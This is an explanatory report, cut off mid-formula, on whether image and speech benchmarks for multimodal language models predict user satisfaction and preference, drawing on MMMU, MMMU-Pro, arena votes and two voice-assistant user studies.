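# Do capability benchmarks for multimodal language models capture user experience, and how is experience measured?

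## What do multimodal benchmarks measure, and what is user experience?

A multimodal language model takes images, audio or video as well as text. The term covers both vision-language models and large audio models, which people use to read charts, ask about a photograph or hold a spoken conversation. Developers and buyers compare these models mostly through capability benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test items that a program scores, meant to measure what a model can do. User experience is how people find using the system, including how easy it is, how much they trust it and how satisfied they are. Whether benchmark scores predict user experience is an empirical question. Much of the best recent evidence comes from text-only assistants, so applying it to images or speech requires some care.

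### One item, from image to score

*MMMU* (Yue, Ni and colleagues, 2023) is a benchmark of college-level questions about images. About 50 university students collected its 11,550 questions from textbooks and online sources. They favoured questions whose answers appeared separately, such as at the back of the book, to reduce the chance that a model had seen a question and its answer together in training. The questions span 30 subjects, and 94% are multiple choice.

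One public health question describes a trial in China of a vaccine against EV71, a virus that causes hand, foot and mouth disease. The task is to find the incidence of the disease in the placebo group, per 1,000 person-years, from an image of a results table. The options are 18.5, 4.9, 19.3 and 21.8. The relevant row has 90 cases over 4,873 person-years, and 90 / 4,873 × 1,000 gives 18.5, option A.

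GPT-4V, OpenAI's 2023 vision model, used the wrong row. The table's first row combines hand, foot and mouth disease with herpangina, a related throat infection, and has 94 cases. That gives 19.3, which is option C.

A scoring program then uses pattern-matching rules to find the final answer in the reply and compares it with the key. A match earns 1 and anything else earns 0. If the program finds no valid answer, it picks an option at random for a multiple-choice question and marks an open question wrong. The benchmark score is the number of correct answers divided by the number of questions. GPT-4V got 0 on this question. In a test set of 10,500 questions, each one counts for about a hundredth of a percentage point.

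Only the final answer counts. GPT-4V used the right formula and showed its working, but made one mistake that a reader with the table could have caught. A reply of "C" with no explanation would have scored the same. The answer key can also be debatable. For a political cartoon about the United States, GPT-4V chose "Imperialist", but the key was "Savior", on the reasoning that the cartoonist approved. Such cases seem to account for few of the errors, though. Expert annotators reviewed 150 of GPT-4V's errors and attributed 2% to faulty annotation, 1% to the program's failure to extract the answer, and 35% to errors of perception.

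### Where the leading models stand

Yue and colleagues also gave 900 of the questions to 90 final-year college students, three per subject, who could use their textbooks but not the internet. The worst performers scored 76.2% and the best scored 88.6%. GPT-4V scored 56.8% on the same questions.

Some MMMU questions could be answered without their images. *MMMU-Pro* (Yue, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) tested this by giving the questions to four text-only models. One question asked for labels on a figure of a virus infecting a bacterium. Llama-3-70B replied that it did not see the image, but still chose the correct answer based on the usual order of the stages. Part of the MMMU score therefore reflected textbook knowledge and educated guessing. This is a problem of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what its makers say it measures.

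MMMU-Pro is the repaired version of MMMU. Yue and colleagues ran four text-only models ten times on each question, dropped the questions that at least three of them usually got right, and raised the number of options from four to ten. They also made a second copy of every question as a screenshot or photo with no typed text, because people often send questions to models this way. The official score averages the results on the two forms. GPT-4o fell from 69.1% on MMMU to 54.0% with typed questions and 49.7% with screenshots. LLaVA-OneVision-72B, an open model, scored 38.0% with typed questions and 24.0% with screenshots.

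Those figures are from 2024, and models have since nearly reached the test's ceiling. On Artificial Analysis' *MMMU-Pro Benchmark*, a public leaderboard, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Carbon scored 89% in late 2026 and Gemini 4 Argon scored 88%. Yue and colleagues estimated from the original students' answers that human experts would score 73.0% to 85.4%. Vals AI's *MMMU Pro* (2026), another leaderboard, had Claude Fable 5.1 at 90.64% in September, on an easier version with four options. Vals AI has stopped running the benchmark on new models because scores have saturated. The eleven models behind the leader scored between 88.0% and 89.9%, and Vals AI puts the standard deviation of a score at about one point, so their order means very little. Google DeepMind lists two other tests under multimodal understanding in its Gemini 4 results, Chartography and Blueprint-Bench 2, where the best scores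 are 72.5% and 58.6%.

The bottom of the Vals AI table is odd too. Qwen 3.5 Plus is last with 22.77%, roughly what blind guessing among four options would give, while the related Qwen 3.5 Flash has 81.91%. It is more likely that many of Plus's answers ran past the length limit, or that the scoring program could not read them, than that only one of the two models can process images. A benchmark score always depends on the test set-up as well as the model.

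### What ISO means by user experience

The standard definitions come from the 9241 series of ISO, the International Organization for Standardization. *Ergonomics of human-system interaction* (2019), the part on human-centred design, defines user experience as a person's "perceptions and responses that result from the use and/or anticipated use" of a product or system. (ISO reviewed this part in 2025 and left it in force.) The notes to the definition include emotions, beliefs, preferences, comfort, behaviour and accomplishments before, during and after use. They also say that experience depends partly on brand image and on the user's skills, personality and earlier experiences, so two people can have different experiences of the same reply.

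Usability is narrower. It is the extent to which particular users, in a particular context, reach particular goals with effectiveness, efficiency and satisfaction. ISO spells out the three components:

- Effectiveness is the "accuracy and completeness with which users achieve specified goals".
- Efficiency is the resources used, such as time, effort and money, relative to the results.
- Satisfaction is how far the user's physical, cognitive and emotional responses meet the user's needs and expectations. In studies of language models it usually comes down to the user's own rating of how well an interaction met their needs, and the word has that meaning from here on.

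The usability part of ISO's *Ergonomics of human-system interaction* (2018) adds that usability is an outcome of use, not an attribute of a product. This is the biggest difference between usability and what a benchmark measures. ISO defines effectiveness by what users achieve, so MMMU accuracy only resembles it, because MMMU has no users. Someone has already chosen a legible image and written a complete question, and nobody has to understand the reply or act on it.

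The accuracy score also doesn't measure efficiency. In the Vals AI results, Claude Fable 5.1 averaged 37 seconds per question, while Gemini 3.7 Flash averaged 6 seconds and scored 1.7 points lower. Someone using a phone in a shop might reasonably choose the faster model.

Some user goals, such as getting advice or finding creative ideas, are hard to write an answer key for. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding User Experience in Large Language Model Interactions*, surveyed 411 people about text assistants and asked about satisfaction separately for each type of use. About 40% had used an assistant for advice or creative ideas, but the survey spread mostly through the social media of graduate students and professors, so the percentage may not hold for other users. It would also be hard to write an answer key for requests involving images, such as when someone photographs a room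 and asks how to furnish it.

### A misread medicine label

Satisfaction, preference and helpfulness are easy to confuse. Suppose a parent photographs a bottle of children's medicine and asks how much to give. The dose on the label is 5 ml. One model immediately answers 10 ml, in two friendly sentences. Another replies that glare hides part of the label and asks for a second photo.

The parent has no reason to doubt the fluent reply and rates it five out of five. That is satisfaction, and it is high.

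Preference is a choice between two responses or two models. A parent who sees both replies may well pick the fluent one, since the other means more work. A preference also doesn't show whether either response was good. If the second model had answered 15 ml, the parent would still have been choosing between two wrong doses.

Helpfulness is how much a response advances the user's actual goal, whether or not the user can tell. The user's goal was a safe dose, so the fluent reply was worse than no reply, and the request for another photo helped somewhat.

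A capability benchmark whose answer key is "5 ml" would score the fluent reply 0. It would probably score the cautious reply 0 too, because that reply contains no dose. The wider user experience continues after the conversation. If a pharmacist corrects the dose the next day, the parent may lose trust in the model, but the five-out-of-five rating stays in the data.

Each of these needs its own method. Researchers measure satisfaction with questionnaires and preference with side-by-side votes, for instance on an arena, a public site where users compare two anonymous models. In an interactive evaluation, people pursue their own tasks with a live model and then judge it. Some researchers rely on implicit feedback, which is user behaviour they interpret as a sign of satisfaction or dissatisfaction, such as rephrasing a question or leaving. Others use an AI judge, a model that scores or compares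 other models' responses in place of a person. Helpfulness is harder to measure, because someone has to check the reply against the label.

### Correlation between scores and opinions

Studies of whether benchmarks predict users' opinions usually report a correlation across models. Each model contributes two numbers, a benchmark score x and a user measure y such as a mean rating. Pearson's correlation, r, runs from −1 to 1 and expresses how closely the points lie to a straight line:

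r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √( Σ(x − x̄)² · Σ(y − ȳ)² )

Here x̄ and ȳ are the means over all models. R-squared is the share of the variation in users' ratings that a fitted prediction accounts for. With one benchmark and a straight line, it equals r², so a correlation of 0.7 leaves about half of the variation unexplained. In an ordinary regression on several benchmarks, adding another benchmark never lowers R-squared, even if that benchmark is useless. A high R-squared from many benchmarks and few models is therefore weak evidence that the benchmarks predict users' ratings.

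Rank correlation uses only the order of the models. Suppose a benchmark ranks four models A, B, C, D and users rank them A, C, B, D.

| Model | Benchmark rank | Users' rank | Difference d | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 2 | 3 | −1 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| D | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

Kendall's tau is the number of pairs of models that two orderings agree on, minus the number they disagree on, divided by the total number of pairs. Four models make six pairs, and the two orderings here disagree only on B and C, so tau is (5 − 1) / 6 = 0.67. Spearman's rho is Pearson's correlation computed on the ranks. Without ties it equals 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)), where n is the number of models, and here that is 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. Because the two measures give different values for the same orderings, a tau from one study and a rho from another are not directly comparable.

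Neither figure is impressive with only four models. Four of the 24 possible orderings have a tau of 0.67 or higher against the benchmark's order, so a random ranking would reach that level one time in six.

Pearson's r has a different weakness, which matters now that leading models have such similar scores. Suppose four invented models have benchmark scores of 90, 89, 88 and 60 and mean user ratings of 4.0, 4.1, 4.2 and 2.5. Users rank the top three in the reverse of their benchmark order, so tau is 0, but r is 0.99 because the fourth model is far below the rest on both measures. Somebody choosing among the top three would do better to ignore the benchmark. Correlations of any kind can also be perfect when users dislike every model in the study.

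### Benchmarks with "human-centric" in the name

Readers looking for user studies will find benchmarks labeled "human-centric." The label has at least two meanings in these benchmarks, and neither concerns users' experience.

In *Human-MME* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2025), it refers to pictures of people. The benchmark has 19,945 image-question pairs about people's faces, bodies and clothing, the objects they handle, and their likely intentions and emotions. *Human-MME* also uses Kendall's tau, but for a different purpose. Some questions require the model to rank four images by how many of three given features the people in them show. Tau is then used to compare the model's ranking with the answer key, and no rankings come from users.

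*Human-Centric Framework for Large Multimodal Models Evaluation* introduces HumaniBench, a benchmark in which "human-centric" refers to values. Its 32,000 image-question pairs cover fairness, ethics, empathy and inclusivity, along with reasoning, robustness and the handling of several languages. Experts validated the labels, which were produced with AI assistance. The empathy score measures performance on a fixed set of questions, so finding out whether a worried user felt understood would still require asking the user.

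## Do image benchmarks predict which models users prefer?

Image benchmarks predict users' preferences fairly well when the models differ a lot in quality, and poorly when they are close in quality. The evidence comes from comparing benchmark scores with arena ratings, which summarise the votes of people who supply their own images.

### The WildVision votes

In an early comparison, *WILDVISION* (Lu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) ran an arena with more than 20 vision-language models for 102 days. Users uploaded an image, chatted with two models side by side, and voted for either model, a tie or "both bad". Of the 8,076 votes, 1,326 (16%) were "both bad". Lu and colleagues converted the votes into ratings, in which a 100-point lead means an expected win rate of about 64%.

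They then computed Spearman's rho between these ratings and several benchmarks. The highest value, 0.94, was for their own WildVision-Bench, which uses questions from the arena's users and an AI judge. MM-Vet, whose questions require several visual skills at once, came second, followed by MMMU and MMStar. MMBench and MathVista, which test fine-grained perception and mathematical reasoning about images, correlated less with the ratings. The leaderboard lists MMMU scores for 19 of its 22 models, which give a rho of 0.81.

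That is a strong correlation, but some individual models are badly out of place:

| Model | MMMU score (%) | Arena rating | Battles |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 62.8 | 1235 | 434 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 59.4 | 1100 | 908 |
| Reka-Flash | 56.3 | 1107 | 513 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 50.2 | 1002 | 419 |
| CogVLM | 32.1 | 1016 | 1,024 |
| InstructBLIP | 30.6 | 862 | 807 |

GPT-4o ranks first of the 19 models on both measures, and InstructBLIP ranks last on both. CogVLM is the outlier, as it scored 18 points below Claude 3 Haiku on MMMU but has a rating 14 points higher. That lead means an expected win rate of 52% and is well within the margin of error, given only 419 battles for Haiku, so the two models were about level in rating.

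This counterexample is open to some doubt, though. Lu and colleagues also rated the models separately on three types of question and three types of image. Haiku led CogVLM in five of these six categories, including by 61 points on descriptive questions and 84 on images of objects. CogVLM led only on recognition questions, by 10 points. CogVLM's overall rating is higher than its rating in any of the six categories, so the apparent tie may be due in large part to votes outside them.

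Reka-Flash and Claude 3 Opus were also close overall, differing by 3 points on MMMU and 7 in their overall ratings. But users rated Reka-Flash 63 points higher on images from expert domains and Opus 42 points higher on entertainment images. Neither the MMMU score nor the overall rating would have been much help to someone choosing between them for a particular use.

### Why a high correlation can mislead

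Eight of the 19 models scored between 47.9% and 62.8% on MMMU, and the other eleven scored between 30.6% and 38.2%. When each model in the upper group is paired with each model in the lower group, the model with the higher MMMU score also did better in the votes in 87 of the 88 pairs. The exception is the pair of CogVLM and Haiku.

In the lower group, the two measures agree on the order of 31 of the 55 pairs of models and disagree on 22, and the other two pairs are tied on MMMU. This agreement is only slightly better than chance. Rho in this group is 0.22, but it is sensitive to which models are included, and leaving out CogVLM raises it to 0.51.

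This is called range restriction. A correlation depends on how much the models differ as well as on how good the benchmark is. If the relationship is a straight line with the same scatter everywhere, the correlation r′ in a narrower group is

r′ = r·u / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

where r is the correlation among all the models and u is the standard deviation of the benchmark scores in the narrow group divided by the standard deviation among all of them. For the 19 models Pearson's r is 0.89. The lower group's MMMU scores have about a fifth of the full spread (u = 0.21), so the formula predicts a correlation of 0.38. The actual figure is 0.21, and with eleven models the difference between 0.38 and 0.21 could easily be chance. No special flaw in MMMU is needed to explain most of the drop.

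The upper group had a rho of 0.76. Its scores spanned 15 points, so in 2024 MMMU was still somewhat useful for choosing among the better models.

### MMMU-Pro and Vision Arena

Scores have risen a lot since then. A more recent comparison uses LMArena's *Vision Arena* (2025), which listed 79 models with 532,681 votes on 6 October 2025. Vals AI has MMMU-Pro scores for the same versions of 26 of those models. The table gives the correlations for both comparisons, with rough 95% intervals that treat the models as independent. Several models come from the same company, so they aren't quite independent, and the true uncertainty is probably larger.

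| Comparison | Models | Spearman's rho | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU and WildVision, all models | 19 | 0.81 | 0.56 to 0.93 |
| Those below 40% on MMMU | 11 | 0.22 | −0.45 to 0.74 |
| MMMU-Pro and Vision Arena, all matched models | 26 | 0.87 | 0.72 to 0.94 |
| The 14 with the highest arena ratings | 14 | 0.32 | −0.27 to 0.74 |

The pattern is the same as in WildVision, with a different benchmark and far more votes. Among the top 14 models, MMMU-Pro scores and the ratings put 53 of the 91 pairs in the same order.

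Noise in the votes explains only part of the mismatch between benchmark scores and user preferences. GPT-4.1 had a rating of 1207 ± 8 and GPT-5 mini had 1173 ± 10, so users had a small but real preference for GPT-4.1. But GPT-5 mini scored higher on MMMU-Pro, 78.9% to 72.4%. Someone choosing by that benchmark would have picked GPT-5 mini, which loses about 55% of the votes between the two. GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting and GPT-4.1 mini tied at 1194, despite an 11-point gap on MMMU-Pro.

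The order of the leading models is also uncertain in the votes, so a benchmark can't be expected to reproduce it. In March 2026 the site, by then called Arena (2026), had 694,202 image votes on 102 models. Its intervals placed the seventh-ranked model anywhere from fifth to sixteenth, and the seventeenth-ranked model, which had only 1,446 votes, anywhere from sixth to twenty-eighth.

The kinds of votes counted in the ranking also change. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) records that from May the site also counted votes from ordinary chats that it had turned into battles. These chats involve longer and harder requests and more coding than the usual battles, and Arena warned that scores might shift slightly as it added them. A reported correlation with Vision Arena therefore needs to include the date of the ranking used.

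By October 2026, Arena had added GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5 to the image ranking. MMMU-Pro is of very little use for predicting how users will rank models like these, because the leading models now score almost the same on it. With so little real variation in the scores, their correlation with votes would be close to zero whatever users thought of the models.

A harder or better-chosen test might predict user preferences more accurately. *PerceptionRubrics* (2026), a benchmark of fine-grained visual perception, ranked five models in the same order as user votes on Vision Arena (Pearson's r = 0.916). The models were GPT-5.4, Qwen3-VL-235B, GPT-4o, Kimi K2.6 and MiMo-V2.5. Two older image-captioning benchmarks agreed much less with the votes. One, DOCCI, gave nearly identical scores to models with clearly different Vision Arena ratings.

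However, the comparison covers only five models. A random order would match the votes perfectly one time in 120, and the 95% interval for the Pearson correlation runs from about 0.2 to 0.99. The benchmark's developers also made the comparison themselves. The result is promising, but it doesn't yet show that the benchmark can predict which of two closely matched models users prefer.

### The stronger result for text

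Schaeffer, Koura and colleagues (2025) reported that, for text-only assistants, most academic benchmarks correlate strongly with human preferences (*Correlating and Predicting Human Evaluations of Language Models from Natural Language Processing Benchmarks*). They ran 160 benchmarks on four Llama 2 Chat models (7, 13, 34 and 70 billion parameters). They also had 2,104 paid annotators compare each model's responses with those of GPT-3.5 on a seven-point scale. At least three annotators judged each of the 11,291 single-turn and 2,081 multi-turn comparisons.

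Benchmark scores correlated highly with ratings in every broad area of use, but not in some narrower categories. Ratings for safety, adversarial harmfulness and adversarial dishonesty fell as scores on most benchmarks rose. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that more capable models may be easier to push into breaking the rules, or that the safety benchmarks may not be very good. Ratings for language assistance, such as making a sentence friendlier, and for open question answering had almost no correlation with most benchmarks. The result for open question answering is surprising because some of the benchmarks were question-answering tests.

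Schaeffer and colleagues also tried to predict the human ratings from the benchmarks. They fitted a linear regression on all the benchmarks using three of the four models, predicted the ratings of the fourth, and repeated this with each model left out in turn. Most predictions were close to the actual ratings. The researchers caution that results from only four models may not generalise to others.

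That caution is very important because the four models come from one family and differ mainly in size, so anything that improves with size will correlate with everything else that does. Predicting the 34-billion-parameter model's results takes little more than knowing that it falls between the 13- and 70-billion-parameter ones. The number of models also explains why Schaeffer and colleagues found only three underlying dimensions when they decomposed the full table of correlations. Subtracting the mean from four scores leaves only three free to vary, so four models can't produce more than three dimensions.

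The study is good evidence that larger models in a family do better both on benchmarks and with human raters, but it doesn't show that benchmarks can rank the leading assistants from different companies. In the text ranking that Arena (2026) published on 22 November, based on 9.2 million votes, Gemini 4 Carbon was first with 1,527 and Claude Fable 5.2 was eighth with 1,502, a 25-point gap that gives Gemini an expected win rate of about 54%. Claude Opus 4.6, a much older model, was one point above Fable 5.2. Text benchmarks would have to be extremely precise to predict differences this small.

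### Is there really a difference between text and images?

Much of the apparent difference probably comes from which models the researchers compared. If so, image benchmarks should also predict user preferences well within a single family, as they do in the October 2025 data. Six families in the matched set have models of more than one size: GPT-5, GPT-4.1, GPT-4o, Llama 4, Llama 3.2 and Gemini 1.5. In all ten within-family pairs, the larger model had both the higher MMMU-Pro score and the higher arena rating. The reversals among the top 14 are mostly between families or between generations, as with GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 mini.

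Models from the same family tend to be trained in similar ways and to write in a similar style, so they differ mostly in capability. Models from different families also differ in tone, length and formatting, which MMMU-Pro does not score. This explanation would apply equally to text benchmarks.

Another explanation, specific to images, is that answering a question about an image takes both perception and knowledge, and a model may be much better at one than the other. LMSYS (2024), the group that started the arena, found that Claude 3 Opus was well ahead of Gemini 1.5 Flash in its text ranking, but the two performed similarly in its first image ranking. Some MMMU questions can be answered without the image, so strong text knowledge can raise a model's score even if its perception is weaker. That might be why Opus had the second-highest MMMU score in the WildVision table but only the fourth-highest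 rating among the same 19 models.

Users' questions also differ from benchmark questions. *VisionArena* (Chou, Dunlap and colleagues, 2024) analysed 230,000 conversations about images from the same arena. Most of the questions required reading text in the image, and many were homework problems or questions about diagrams, similar to those in MMMU. But the battles, where people vote, had a larger share of captioning, humour and creative writing than the ordinary chats. Such requests usually have no single right answer, and style influences the vote more. The estimated coefficient for the effect of response length on the vote was 0.46 for captioning and 0.19 for homework. A benchmark made of exam questions will probably predict votes on homework better than votes on captions.

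Still, the same training can improve both benchmark scores and predicted user preference. Chou and colleagues fine-tuned two copies of a base model, one on conversations from the arena and the other on LLaVA-Instruct-158K, an existing training set. The copy trained on arena conversations scored 17 points higher on MMMU and 46 points higher on WildVision-Bench. WildVision-Bench uses an AI judge's verdicts, not users' votes, so the 46-point gain is only in predicted preference.

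## Do speech benchmarks predict user satisfaction?

Speech benchmarks sometimes predict what users think of a model, but less reliably than image benchmarks do. The two main studies seem to contradict each other. In one, no benchmark came close to reproducing users' preferences. In the other, an average over 40 benchmark tasks correlated at 0.85 with users' ratings. Much of the difference probably comes from what the benchmarks tested and which models the researchers compared.

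### Spoken questions with written answers

*Mind the Gap! Static and Interactive Evaluations of Large Audio Models* (Li, Held and colleagues, 2025) introduces TalkArena, where people speak a request and read replies from two systems. The 484 paid participants lived in the United States and had all used a chatbot before. They could ask for anything they would expect from a voice assistant, then chose the better reply or said they had no preference. The researchers collected 500 votes on each of the 15 possible pairs of six systems, 7,500 in all, and ranked the systems with the Bradley–Terry model, which turns pairwise votes into one strength score per system.

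Five of the systems processed audio directly: GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Qwen2-Audio, Typhoon 1.5 and DiVA. The sixth was a pipeline in which the speech recogniser Whisper transcribed the request and Llama 3 8B, a small text-only model, answered from the transcript alone. Users still liked the pipeline best, with DiVA second.

The benchmark results were very different from those of the user study. Li and colleagues tested the same systems, plus four weaker models they had left out of the user study, on 20 existing speech datasets covering 14 kinds of task. GPT-4o came first on six of the 14 tasks and in the top three on eleven. The pipeline never came first and reached the top three only once, for classifying accents.

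No speech dataset's ranking of the six systems had a Kendall's tau above 0.33 with users' preferences. A tau of 0.33 means that 10 of the 15 pairs of systems are in the same order as in users' preferences, and a random ranking would do at least that well 23% of the time. Among twenty independent random rankings, at least one would have a tau above 0.33 about 95% of the time. None of the speech datasets did, perhaps because they tend to rank the models similarly.

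Combining the datasets improved prediction only a little. Li and colleagues adjusted for heavy overlap between datasets, then fitted a regression that predicted each vote from the differences between the two models' benchmark scores. The scores explained 30% of the variation in votes (R-squared 0.30). Adding model identity raised that to 99%, so users had consistent preferences that the benchmark scores mostly didn't predict. The 30% is a rough figure because six systems are too few to separate the effects of benchmark scores and model identity very well.

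The two systems users liked most, DiVA and the pipeline, have the lowest unweighted averages of the six across the 13 tasks with percentage scores. DiVA averages 35.4 and the pipeline 33.5, compared with 46.0 for GPT-4o.

Two datasets did have a significant positive relationship with votes in the regression. One was Public-SG-Speech, a question-answering test that a model can solve from a transcript alone. The other had a larger effect and asks models to guess a speaker's age, which every model did worse than random guessing. It's hard to see how guessing ages slightly better would improve a reply. Li and colleagues suspect that the test reflects a systematic bias in the models, but with only 20 datasets and six systems, the relationship could also be a coincidence.

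Users' requests explain a lot of this. In a sample of 100 recordings, users asked for knowledge in 50% ("What is galaxy?"), asked for advice in 17%, chatted in 16% and gave the model a task, such as summarising a book, in 10%. A transcript keeps nearly everything that matters in requests like these, but many of the benchmarks test whether a model can tell a speaker's gender, accent or emotion from the voice.

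Li and colleagues also read 100 of the explanations that participants gave for their votes. The most common reasons were:

- Level of detail (31%). Users generally preferred specific, in-depth replies.
- Helpfulness (24%), which mostly meant answering the question instead of refusing or missing the point.
- Language (12%). Some models replied in a language other than the user's.
- Accuracy (11%).
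- Human-likeness (11%), on which users disagreed. One liked an AI that admitted it couldn't have opinions, and another preferred a model that was friendly and inquisitive.

The figure for accuracy could be low even if users cared about it, because they can't use accuracy to choose between two models that can both say what a galaxy is.

TalkArena may also have put GPT-4o at a disadvantage, since it was the only one of the six models tuned for spoken conversation. Participants wanted detail, and a reply that works well aloud can seem to lack it when read on a screen. They also judged only one reply at a time, so the votes don't measure how a model handles a follow-up question.

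### Ten-minute conversations

In *Putting HUMANS first*, Gan, Held and Yang (2026) studied conversations closer to ordinary use of a voice assistant. They had 776 native English speakers in the United States each talk to one of seven systems for ten minutes. About 20% of the conversations were open chat, 40% had a goal such as planning a week of meals, and 40% required the assistant to act through simulated tools, for instance by booking a flight or posting about a food festival.

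Participants then rated the conversation from 1 to 6 on overall satisfaction, speech understanding, naturalness, response quality and task effectiveness. The satisfaction item appeared on the rating page as "Overall Recommendation", which is not quite the same thing. The page also had instructions to be critical and a note that most ratings should fall between 2 and 5.

Gan and colleagues tested the systems on 40 tasks from five speech benchmarks, with 15,964 items in total, and weighted each task equally in the score. The table's last column gives the share of required steps that each system completed in the conversations with tools.

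| System | Benchmark score | Overall satisfaction (± standard error) | Tool steps completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-audio | 0.575 | 4.98 ± 0.09 | 67.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.589 | 4.66 ± 0.11 | 61.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini pipeline | 0.498 | 4.51 ± 0.12 | 64.1% |
| Qwen3-Omni-30B | 0.575 | 4.21 ± 0.14 | 36.6% |
| Voxtral Small 24B | 0.507 | 3.98 ± 0.14 | 44.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini-audio | 0.466 | 3.69 ± 0.15 | 55.7% |
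| Ultravox 8B | 0.384 | 3.34 ± 0.16 | 30.1% |

Pearson's correlation between the benchmark scores and overall satisfaction is 0.85. However, GPT-4o-audio and Qwen3-Omni both have a benchmark score of 0.575, and users rated them 4.98 and 4.21. This difference of 0.77 is very unlikely to be noise (95% interval roughly 0.44 to 1.10), and it is nearly half the gap between the highest- and lowest-rated systems.

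Tool use seems to account for part of that difference. GPT-4o-audio completed almost twice as many of the required steps as Qwen3-Omni. Function calling is one of the 40 benchmark tasks and contributes 2.5% of the score, but 40% of the conversations in the user study depended on it. The published averages imply that GPT-4o-audio led by about 1.1 points in conversations with tools and about 0.55 in the others. Different weights would therefore have narrowed the mismatch but not removed it.

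### How precise is a correlation from seven models?

The correlation of 0.85 is a very rough estimate, because it rests on seven points. The usual way to get an interval is to convert r to a scale on which its error is approximately normal:

z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r))

For r = 0.851, z is 1.26. The standard error of z is 1/√(n − 3), where n is the number of models. With seven models, it is 1/√4 = 0.5. The 95% interval for z is 1.26 ± 1.96 × 0.5, or 0.28 to 2.24. Converting both ends back to correlations gives 0.27 to 0.98.

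Benchmark scores would account for 7% of the variation in satisfaction between models at the low end of the interval and 96% at the high end. The 776 conversations make each model's average rating fairly precise, but they do little to narrow the interval because they don't add models.

The correlation also depends a good deal on Ultravox, which is well behind the other models on both measures. Without it, r falls to 0.72, and the interval for the remaining six models includes zero. The same range restriction weakened the image benchmarks among closely matched models.

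### What users complained about

Of the 741 participants who left comments, 621 mentioned some dissatisfaction or suggested an improvement. Gan and colleagues had GPT-5.2 sort these comments into 25 categories, allowing more than one per comment. Robotic or unnatural speech came up in 42.8%, stilted conversation in 18.8% and excessive verbosity in 17.2%. At least one of the three appeared in 56.7% of the comments. The paper's appendix also gives 78.9%, but that figure is the sum of the three shares and counts some comments more than once. Failure to carry out a task came up in 23.7%, slow replies in 23.0%, poor speech recognition in 8.7% and incorrect information in 4.7%.

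The ratings suggest that users care more about whether an assistant is helpful than about how it talks. Across individual conversations, overall satisfaction correlated most strongly with task effectiveness (0.78) and response quality (0.77), then with speech understanding (0.67), and least with naturalness (0.63).

These findings are compatible because the comments show how often something bothered people, while the correlations show how closely it was related to their overall ratings. Nearly every system sounded somewhat robotic. The complaint appeared in about 40% of the critical comments on GPT-4o-audio, the best-liked system, and 45% of those on Ultravox, the least liked. A fault that common can be the most frequent complaint yet explain little about why one conversation went better than another. The GPT-4o-mini pipeline had the highest share of complaints about robotic speech, at 50.6%,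 and still came third in satisfaction.

Many of the complaints were also mild. One participant wrote that the assistant was sometimes slow but the experience was otherwise "quite pleasant". GPT-4o-audio had the highest rate of complaints about slow replies, at 38.6%.

There are reasons to be cautious about the order of the correlations. Participants filled in all five ratings at once, and someone who was pleased overall would probably have rated everything a bit higher. They could also earn an extra dollar for completing an assigned goal, on top of at most $2.50 for the conversation, which may have made task effectiveness matter more to them than it would at home. Naturalness also matters, since its correlation of 0.63 is still substantial.

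If a model sounds bad enough, users can rate it below a less competent one. In the conversations with tools, GPT-4o-mini-audio completed 55.7% of the steps and Qwen3-Omni 36.6%, but users rated Qwen3-Omni slightly higher, 3.73 to 3.52. Of the critical comments on GPT-4o-mini-audio, 31% mentioned a voice or language that changed unexpectedly, compared with 7% across all the systems.

### Why do the two studies disagree?

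The studies differ in almost every part of their design.

| | TalkArena | HUMANS |
|---|---|---|
| Task | One spoken request of the user's choice | A ten-minute conversation, usually with an assigned goal |
| Output | Text | Speech |
| User measure | Choice between two replies | Rating of one conversation |
| Systems | Six | Seven |
| Benchmarks | 20 datasets, compared singly and in a regression | Average of 40 tasks |
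| Agreement | tau of 0.33 at most for a single dataset | r = 0.85 for the average |

Some of the apparent disagreement arises because HUMANS and TalkArena report different correlation coefficients. The seven pairs of numbers that give r = 0.85 in HUMANS give a tau of about 0.67, which is still twice the best figure in TalkArena.

An average over many tests usually predicts better than any single test, because the quirks of individual tests partly cancel out. Averaging probably helped in HUMANS, but it can't be the whole explanation, since averaging the TalkArena benchmarks puts the users' two favourite systems last. The content of the tests seems to matter more. The 40 tasks in HUMANS include trivia questions, requests for advice, function calling, response time and the sound quality of the speech, all of which came up in the conversations. The TalkArena datasets include some question answering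 and instruction following, but they mostly test recognition of things in a recording.

The choice of models also favoured HUMANS. Li and colleagues included only the six systems that did best on their benchmarks in the user study, while Gan and colleagues deliberately chose a wide range.

The effect of using votes rather than ratings is harder to judge. A side-by-side vote can reveal a small difference that two separate groups of raters would miss, but a vote for the longer of two written replies doesn't mean the user would have enjoyed hearing it. Neither study collected both votes and ratings, so we can't directly separate this effect from those of the other differences between the studies.

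The studies agree that a pipeline built on a good text model can beat a model that processes speech directly. Llama 3 8B with Whisper did so in TalkArena. In HUMANS, users rated the GPT-4o-mini pipeline 4.51 and the audio version of GPT-4o-mini 3.69.

### Can reweighting the benchmark do better?

If a plain average gives function calling too little weight, better weights might predict satisfaction more accurately. Gan and colleagues tried to learn them from the users' ratings, and report a correlation of 0.98 from just 100 benchmark items. The method works like this:

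1. Describe each of the 15,964 items by its sound, its wording, whether it needs audio, and how 18 models scored on it. Sort the items into 100 clusters of similar items, and keep the one nearest the centre of each cluster.
2. Represent each of the seven systems by its 100 scores, x, and its average satisfaction rating, y, rescaled to run from 0 to 1.
3. Set one system aside. On the other six, fit a prediction ŷ = w·x + b, where w is a list of 100 weights and b is a constant.
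4. Use the fitted weights to predict the ratings of all seven systems, and correlate the predictions with the actual ratings.
5. Repeat with each system set aside in turn, and average the seven correlations.

Step 3 needs some care, because there are 100 weights and only six ratings. Infinitely many sets of weights would fit the six ratings perfectly, and most of them would be useless for a new system. Ridge regression deals with this by penalising large weights. It minimises

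Σ(y − ŷ)² + α Σw²

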